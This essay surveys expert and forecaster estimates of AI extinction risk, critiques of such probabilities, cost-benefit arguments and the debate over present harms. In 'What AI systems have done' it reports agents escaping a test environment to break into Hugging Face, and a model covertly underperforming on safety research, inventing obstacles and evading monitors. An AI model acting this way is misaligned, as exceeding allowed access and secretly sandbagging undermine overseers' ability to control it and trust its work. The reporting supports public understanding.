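For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who work on AI and got 111 replies, about two-thirds of them from academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents see AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, while others see future AI as an agent that will develop its own drives, including self-preservation. The disagreement is therefore mostly about premises 3 to 5 of Carlsmith's argument, the same premises on which the made-up sceptic and pessimist disagreed.

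The two camps agree more than they appear to in online arguments. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate them. At least a fifth must hold both views, which are compatible.

Field also found that 63% of respondents had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give a system reason to seek power. The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas, and Field concludes that advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. That may be good advice, but the finding does not show that explanation would change anyone's mind, because people who find an idea silly tend not to read about it. Similarly, theologians know more theology than atheists do, but this doesn't settle whether God exists. The most worried respondents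 knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

Experts' views also differ by where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers can see systems that the public cannot. They have also built their careers on the belief that AI will be extremely powerful, so it is hard to know how much extra weight to give their views.

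### AI experts and trained forecasters

Building AI and predicting its effects on the world are different skills, so the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI experts with *superforecasters*, people who have done exceptionally well at predicting events such as elections and wars.

Its largest exercise on extinction was a four-month tournament in 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 169 people took part, and the organisers paid them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 humans left alive. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, gives the figures for extinction from any cause as 6% for experts and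 1% for superforecasters. Hardly anyone changed their mind, despite the payments for persuasion.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked together for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most. Much of the gap reflected differences in their general views of the world, which no single test of an AI system is likely to remove.

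The institute's latest human forecasts, from May and June 2026, are about a different event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Bloomberg*, a Greek report by Insider.gr on a Bloomberg article, gives the median AI expert's estimate as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. Such a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion people alive, so extinction should be less likely, unless humanity dies out too slowly to meet the five-year condition.

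| Study | Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Worried experts | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
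| Rosenberg and colleagues | Sceptics, mainly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | AI experts | Death of over 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | Superforecasters | Death of over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.4% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the 2026 panel also made forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of the catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figure is 10%. The AI behind the Riemann proof was already more than an assistant, so the 10% forecast deserves more weight than it did in June, although the rapid scenario also requires great progress in physical work.

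Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk are less reassuring because they have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders expected slightly too much. These forecasts were about AI's capabilities rather than the harm it will cause, so their accuracy doesn't prove the worried experts right. But superforecasters whose low risk estimates depended on slow progress ought to raise them.

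AI models now make forecasts of this kind as well. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of them, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The economist Harford reports in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that the models put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with answers that varied far less than those of humans. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers largely repeat what people have already published. Citing them as independent support therefore probably means counting the same human guesses twice.

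### Whether such a probability has any basis

In his column, Harford also quotes Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Some critics conclude that people should stop basing policy on these numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help because, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, it would probably give a tiny number that applied only to current technology. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids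 because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and the governments that might control it. The remaining way is to rely on the forecaster's track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record cannot help us judge their forecasts of very rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. A second does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under a common scoring rule. So a person could exaggerate extinction risk ten-thousandfold and still have an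 excellent record on elections.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study the danger. The 2022 tournament gives some support for this, since 42% of the experts had been to effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. When they republished the essay in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead and generally favour putting numbers on forecasts. Narayanan even advises the institute's expert panel. They object to governments treating these particular numbers as if a tested method had produced them.

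Grace replies that governments cannot avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate AI or leave it alone rests on some view of how dangerous it is. Grace argues that it's better to hear the guesses of thousands of informed people than to rely on an official's unspoken one. The survey also refuted the once common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, likewise argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can help policymakers. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, notes that if the risk can't be estimated, we can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either.

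The disagreement between experts and superforecasters matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a testing programme would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With 8.3 billion people alive, it would save about 25 million lives on average if the risk is 3%, about 3 million if it is 0.38%, and about 800 if it is one in a million. A government would probably pay for the programme in either of the first two cases, so the disagreement hardly matters here. A ban on advanced AI would have far greater downsides, including the loss of any medicines AI might have helped to discover. A ban might be worthwhile if the risk is 16% but not if it is 0.38%, and none of these estimates is reliable enough to settle the question.

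A low forecast of extinction doesn't justify doing nothing. As a reader comments under Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, some forecasters may give a low number because they expect governments to step in. Similarly, a low forecast of deaths from house fires doesn't mean that a city can close its fire stations.

### What AI systems have done

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers store and share code. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that 700 agents were involved and that they did it to solve a problem. Hundreds of them had coordinated with one another, according to Insider.gr. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that neither company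 knew at first what was happening.

OpenAI paused its testing while it made the environment more secure. Altman said in an interview quoted by The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* that this was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

This was misalignment in the plain sense that the agents pursued their task in a way OpenAI had not intended. They took outside access because it was useful for the task, which makes this a real, if modest, example of instrumental convergence, unlike the Riemann proof. The attack also counts against the assurance that people would notice in time.

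But the agents were trying to solve a problem, not to gain lasting power over anyone, and breaking into one company falls far short of disempowering humanity. Once OpenAI knew, it could stop the tests and repair the environment. Carlsmith expected people to respond to early failures this way, and such responses are a reason to hope that premise 5, in which power-seeking grows until nearly everyone is disempowered, is false.

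The other case is less conspicuous and in some ways more worrying. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research to make AI more capable, and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, which grew during training, and the company has not found the exact cause.

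Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the safeguard of trying AI on small jobs first, which works only if people can tell when a system is performing as well as it can. Safety research also increasingly relies on AI, so a model that does this research badly without anyone noticing could weaken efforts to detect such models.

Still, the model made no bid for power. The drop coincided with its ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse some of the tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. Its fault was hiding that it was holding back. A model that secretly holds back because of moral objections is misaligned, but it isn't indifferent like the machines in the extinction scenarios.

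Carlsmith's premises give a rough idea of how much such events should change an estimate. With premises 1 and 2 certain, his other numbers gave a total of about 10%. Suppose someone now raises premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, from 40% to 60%:

$$0.60 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.15$$

If the same person also decides that people respond well to warnings and lowers premise 5 from 40% to 27%, the total goes back to 10%. The events of 2026 are better evidence about whether AI systems misbehave than about whether people could stop them. They are no evidence about the last step, from losing power to everyone dying. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but calls the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar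 Bill for AI Pause*.

### Stating a probability to the public

Someone who writes for a newspaper has perhaps one sentence for all this. Here is a misleading one:

> Experts say there is a 16% chance that AI will kill us all.

It uses the mean without mentioning that most researchers gave a much lower figure, turns "extinction or disempowerment" into death, and hides the fact that the survey is from 2023. It also makes a wide spread of guesses sound like an agreed measurement. This version is accurate and not much harder to read:

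In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher saw a 5% chance that AI would one day wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power, but answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

Another accurate option is to give the percentage of people who share a worry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does this well by reporting that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

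Even specialists sometimes report estimates of broader outcomes as estimates of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean answer to the survey's 100-year question, 14.4%, as a figure for "extinction risk", although that question also covered disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 25% chance of human extinction. But according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, Amodei gave that figure for things going "really, really badly", which could mean many things short of extinction.

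The word "catastrophic" also needs care, because a reader who sees only that word can't tell how large an event the estimate covers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The 2026 panel's estimate was only 0.3% by 2030, but it was forecasting the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The same panel's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

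Deadlines and conditions get lost just as easily. The L.A. Times article quotes Hubinger's estimate as being for the next decade, but the summary above it says "this decade", which shortens ten years to about four. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams, a researcher at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Without that condition, his estimate would read as a 70% risk of extinction by 2029 whatever governments do.

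## Weighing extinction risk against nearer-term harms

Someone can accept that AI might cause human extinction and still think other work should come first. The Existential Risk Observatory had the equivalent of three full-time staff when Pledge Times covered it in June 2023, and any time they spent on extinction risk was unavailable for problems such as faulty welfare algorithms. A society can worry about both, so the dispute over priority is mostly about where additional time and money should go.

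### Why extinction might come first

The most obvious reason to give extinction risk more weight than nearer-term harms is scale. A biased hiring program can keep thousands of people from getting a job, while extinction would kill everyone, including those people. Extinction would also be irreversible, because nobody would be left to repair the harm. By contrast, if police arrest a man because of a software error, a court can free him and the city can compensate him.

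This is why people who worry about extinction want to act before there is proof. Engineers made flying safe largely by studying crashes. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that people can't learn about novel risks by trial and error in this way. That is a little too strong for AI, because smaller failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, give some warning. But those failures may not resemble one that would cause extinction.

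The other reason is neglect, since the first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the ten-thousandth. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* finds that existential risks remain largely outside mainstream public health work. The Observatory relied on the argument from neglect in 2021, but it is weaker now, at least where publicity is concerned. By September 2026 Anthropic was warning investors in its share offering that its models could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*.

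### Counting only people alive today

The case for priority does not need any assumptions about the distant future. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% and a programme cuts it by one thousandth of itself, from 1% to 0.999%. With 8.3 billion people alive, the programme saves

$$8{,}300{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 = 83{,}000$$

lives in expectation. This is an average over everything that might happen. In 99,999 cases out of 100,000 the programme makes no difference, and in the remaining one it saves everybody.

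Suppose also that the programme costs $1 billion.

| Risk of extinction | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 830 | $1.2 million |
| 1% | 83,000 | $12,000 |
| 10% | 830,000 | $1,200 |

Whether this is good value depends on who is paying. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. A donor could therefore expect to save more lives through malaria programmes if the risk is 1%, and through the AI programme if it is 10%. The US government, by contrast, usually judges a safety measure worthwhile if it saves an American life for about $10 million. Americans are about one in 24 of the world's people, so the AI programme would cost about $290,000 per American life at a 1% risk, well within the government's limit, and $29 million at 0.01%, which exceeds it.

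The weakest number here is the thousandth, because nobody has measured how much any programme reduces the risk of extinction. If the true figure is a millionth, the estimate falls from 83,000 lives to 83. By contrast, researchers know what mosquito nets achieve because they have given nets to some villages and not to others.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023) apply the government's test to a package of measures against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war. They judge that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion and lower the risk of catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With some 330 million Americans, that would save 330,000 lives in expectation, at about $1.2 million each. They start from risk estimates like Ord's, and the 0.1 points is their own judgement. But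 the package would still pass the test if it worked only a fifth as well as they expect.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, provided the spending works. In Jones's fuller model, most combinations of assumptions justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or about $300 billion for the United States, even with no weight on future generations.

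These are good reasons to spend far more on extinction risk than governments do now, but weaker reasons to put it ahead of nearer-term harms, because a measure can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. Repairing a faulty welfare algorithm might pass by an even wider margin, and neither study makes that comparison.

Counting only present people also gives a reason not to delay AI, since it might cure people who would otherwise die of their illnesses. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. If people's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their income, they should let it run for about 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance that everyone dies in return for incomes more than 50 times higher. If extra income loses its value faster than that, they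 should be much more cautious, unless AI also makes them live longer, in which case they should still accept a sizeable risk.

### Adding future generations

*Longtermism* is the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future. On this view, extinction is worse than 8.3 billion deaths because it also prevents all future lives. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that Earth could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> (ten million billion) more human lives if it stayed habitable for another billion years. The programme that cuts a 1% risk by a thousandth is then worth 100 billion lives in expectation, over a million times more than if only people alive today are counted.

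In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023), Thorstad finds several errors in sums like this. One is to confuse the risk this century with the total risk over humanity's future. A safety programme today might lower the first, but humanity will last a billion years only if it also survives the ten million centuries that follow. Another is to ignore the other dangers people will face once they have escaped this one. The sums also tend to assume that the future population will be as large as the planet can support, although birth rates are falling in most of the world.

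A simple model makes the first two errors easier to see. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, $r$, in every century, and $v$ people live in each century that it survives. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect about $1/r$ centuries in total, with $v/r$ people in them. A programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of getting through by $fr$. Its value is therefore

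$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

With 10 billion people per century, a programme that cuts extinction risk by one thousandth has an expected benefit of 10 million lives, whether the risk is large or small. The size of the risk cancels out because a higher risk gives the programme more to prevent but leaves less of a future to save.

| Risk this century | People alive today | Future with the same risk every century | Future of 10<sup>16</sup> lives |
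|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 830 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 1% | 83,000 | 10 million | 100 billion |
| 10% | 830,000 | 10 million | 1 trillion |

So future generations still add a lot in this model, about 120 times the present-lives figure at a 1% risk, but nothing like a million times. (The model treats AI as the only danger. Any others would bring the 10 million down.)

Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay the same. Humanity may be in an unusually dangerous period, and if it survives the arrival of advanced AI and engineered diseases, it may learn to keep itself safe for a very long time. If so, the huge numbers in the last column apply again. But they then depend on a forecast about the next million years, which is much harder to defend than one about this century.

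People also disagree about a moral question that arithmetic can't settle. Many think that nobody is harmed by never being born, and for them the last two columns are irrelevant. Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government that took the largest numbers seriously would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would be right to refuse. They think democratic governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, adding only what citizens are willing to pay for humanity's long-term future. That seems right for anyone addressing the public, since the figures for people alive today are already large and few readers will dispute that those people count.

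### Why present harms might come first

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made much the same case that August in *Scientific American*. They argued that the real threats from AI are wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, rather than an imagined power to wipe out humanity.

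One advantage of starting with these harms is that they have already happened, so nobody has to estimate their likelihood. In January 2020 the Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, because face-recognition software had matched his photograph to a blurry shop video. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, four months before Barten founded the Observatory.

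People already harmed by AI are identifiable, and someone wronged them, which an expected-value calculation leaves out. A tax office that has ruined a family by mistake owes that family redress, even if the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

People can also check whether a remedy for a nearer-term harm works. An auditor can run a welfare algorithm on old files, count how often it wrongly flags people with a foreign passport, change it and count again. Detroit agreed in 2024 that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition match, and lawyers can check whether the police comply. Measures against extinction can't be checked in a comparable way, because if humanity is still here in 2100, a measure may have worked or there may never have been any danger.

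The Observatory met these objections in June 2023, when it helped organise a petition asking Dutch politicians to take control of AI. Many well-known writers and former politicians signed it, but Marleen Stikker, who directs Waag Futurelab, a technology and society institute in Amsterdam, refused. She told Pledge Times that she agreed with 80% of the petition but could not sign because it used the term "existential risk". She said there was no scientific evidence that AI would wipe out humanity, and that although nobody could rule it out, nobody could rule out the abominable snowman either. She wanted to talk about human rights, democracy and self-determination, and thought that extinction distracted from problems such as disinformation and discrimination. Ilyaz Nasrullah, a computer scientist and columnist, also refused, saying that there was no technological path to AI that could wipe out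 humanity.

The snowman is a poor comparison, because few zoologists would give it a 5% chance of existing and nobody would die if it did. Nasrullah's confidence looks less reasonable after the AI results of 2026. But Stikker was right that nobody had direct evidence of extinction, and the only evidence so far is about earlier steps in the argument. The phrase appeared twice in the petition, which lost the support of someone who agreed with most of the rest because of it.

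Others object to how people choose which disaster counts as the worst. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that the answer depends on culture. They find a different worst case more realistic, in which a few rich countries and companies write the rules for AI and people in poorer countries have to live with systems that ignore their needs and ways of thinking. Extinction would kill people in poor countries too, so this is a weak argument against preventing it. It is a stronger argument against the wider idea of existential risk, because using that idea requires someone to decide what humanity's potential is.

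The most philosophical objection is that tiny probabilities can justify anything. In the thought experiment *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an unimaginably large reward. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Longtermist calculations can have the same problem. If the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction is worth 10,000 lives, more than a vaccination campaign that is certain to save 5,000. If only people alive today count, that chance is worth less than a hundredth of a life, so the problem comes almost entirely from counting future generations.

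### Whether a small chance is enough

Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, wrote *Big bang, low bar* mainly as a reply to the *Nature* editorial. The title refers to the rule in risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency departments order heart tests for many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error, letting some guilty people go so that they rarely convict an innocent one. In both cases, the burden of proof falls on the side whose mistakes would do more damage.

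Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. By that standard, critics who want to set extinction risk aside have to be almost certain they are right, and *Nature*'s editors had given no grounds for such certainty.

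This answers the demand to stop talking about extinction, because even the superforecasters' 0.38% is tens of thousands of times higher than one in 10 million. But it does not show that extinction should take priority over nearer-term harms. Doctors examine everyone who comes in with chest pain, but they don't operate on all of them or turn away patients with broken legs. By the same rule, a ban on advanced AI needs more support than a research programme does.

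Price answers Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. But a donor also needs to know the chance that a particular project will prevent the disaster. Even if the risk is 10%, the chance that one newspaper article prevents it may well be one in many billions. To defend its work, an organisation that informs the public has to give a believable account of how its articles reduce the risk, as well as explaining how bad extinction would be.

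### Measures that serve both

Price doubts that people have to choose between present and future risks. Regulators will have to deal with both together, and decisions made now may limit what is possible later. Barten gave a similar answer when Pledge Times asked whether his organisation was a distraction. He said there was room to talk about both, and that the Observatory supported the European Union's AI Act, which technology companies thought too strict.

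Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen go further. They think present harms can make a disaster more likely and also leave people less able to deal with it. Many of their examples are about power. When Australia proposed in 2021 that Facebook and Google pay for news, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country and Facebook restricted Australian news outlets. Companies that can put that much pressure on a government are a problem for Australian newspapers today, and would be a bigger problem if a government needed to stop one of them from releasing a dangerous system.

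If this is right, reducing some present harms is worth more than it seems, though the argument applies less to others. Wrongful arrests, for example, are a serious injustice, but it is hard to see how preventing them would make loss of control much less likely.

Some rules would help with both kinds of harm. A law that makes companies report serious incidents would cover both a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself and a group of agents that breaks out of a test environment. Independent testing before release could look for racial bias and hidden misbehaviour. The Dutch petition asked for better European regulation and 300 full-time research posts, shared between AI safety, AI and the rule of law, and existential risk. People don't need to agree on which danger is worse to support measures like these. They still have to choose between more specialised kinds of work, which address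 only one kind of harm. Examples are research on whether a model is secretly hiding its abilities, which is meant to help keep AI under control, and a ban on the apps that students use to make fake nude pictures of their classmates.

### How the Lancet commission ranked AI misuse

In October 2026, a commission of 35 people set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a report that sorts hundreds of possible threats to human health, including AI, into a pyramid with four levels. The top level, for threats that could cause human extinction by 2100, contains only two, which the report describes as "nuclear conflict with nuclear famine and the malicious use of AI, including bioweapons development" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*). The next level contains 15 major catastrophic threats, including smoking, air pollution and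 climate change. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely this century, according to Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*.

The label "malicious use" is misleading because it also covers AI that acts without any malicious person behind it. A passage quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* lists "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence" among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

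The commission also estimated how much harm people could avoid, measured in disability-adjusted life-years. Each is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that, for each threat, the commission compared a plausible best future with a plausible worst one from 2025 to 2100. The figures for AI and nuclear war also account for how unlikely those threats are, according to The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years*. For comparison, the COVID-19 pandemic caused the loss of about half a billion healthy years.

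| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100, in billions of healthy years |
|---|---|
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

AI is therefore at the top of the pyramid but well below obesity in expected losses. The figures stop at 2100, so they leave out nearly all future generations, but even so they put AI on a par with 20 COVID-19 pandemics. The commission's aim was to encourage action, according to an editorial in *The Lancet*, and it did not intend to produce a ranking. The losses also overlap, so they cannot be added together.

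The AI figure is also much less solid than the one for obesity. CNN notes that it is theoretical, because no malicious AI event of global magnitude has happened yet. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the report's extinction odds to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters gave very different estimates. As a rough calculation, if 8.3 billion people have an average of 40 healthy years left, they would lose about 330 billion healthy years if they all died now. The expected loss is about 10 billion at the experts' 3%, close to the commission's figure, but only 1.3 billion at the superforecasters' 0.4%, which would put AI below climate change. The commission's own model is more complicated, but AI's place in the table probably depends heavily on which group of forecasters one believes.

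The commission's figures can't settle the argument between Stikker and Barten because the commission studied health, and a wrongful arrest or a racist lending decision hardly registers in years of healthy life. MIT's survey of AI risks comes closer to settling it because its experts rated each risk on one five-point scale across ten areas of harm, including privacy, human rights and unequal treatment as well as physical harm. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure and weapons, which are nearer to the concerns of people who worry about extinction. But the top of that scale is far less severe than extinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that a "catastrophic outcome" could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, and a cyberattack on a few large banks could cause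 such a loss without killing anyone.

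## Testing whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Marleen Stikker's objection that talk of extinction distracts from present problems is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it even if people never agree on which danger matters more. But "distraction" can mean at least three different things.

The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms may be about individual concern. Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone might worry less about biased hiring software. A randomised experiment can test this by showing the warning to some people and not to others, then asking both groups how much the software worries them.

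The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms may be about media and political attention. Newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time, and they could devote it to extinction instead of bias even if the public worried about bias as much as ever. Testing this requires counting articles, hearings and laws about present harms before and after a wave of warnings about extinction, and estimating what the counts would have been without the warnings.

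The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms may be about money and staff. For example, a foundation might stop funding audits of welfare algorithms and fund research on superintelligence instead. Its accounts would show the change, but not whether talk of extinction was the reason.

### Whether warnings make people worry less about present harms

The best evidence on individual concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. The paper reports three online experiments conducted from February to June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. Nobody took part twice. The researchers preregistered all three studies, recording their hypotheses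 and methods in advance.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

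Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. They realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings.

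| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
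| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce a few low p-values by chance.

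If the warnings distracted people from immediate harms, the seven figures for those harms should be negative. Six are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is the best support for the distraction hypothesis in the three experiments, but Study 3 did not reproduce it.

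Study 3 rules out a drop as large as the one in Study 2, but not a small one. Its unadjusted p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so the true effect there could be anything from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. Study 3 also wasn't an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement in each category instead of just one. Even so, a simple average of the two results is a drop of only 0.16 points on a ten-point scale.

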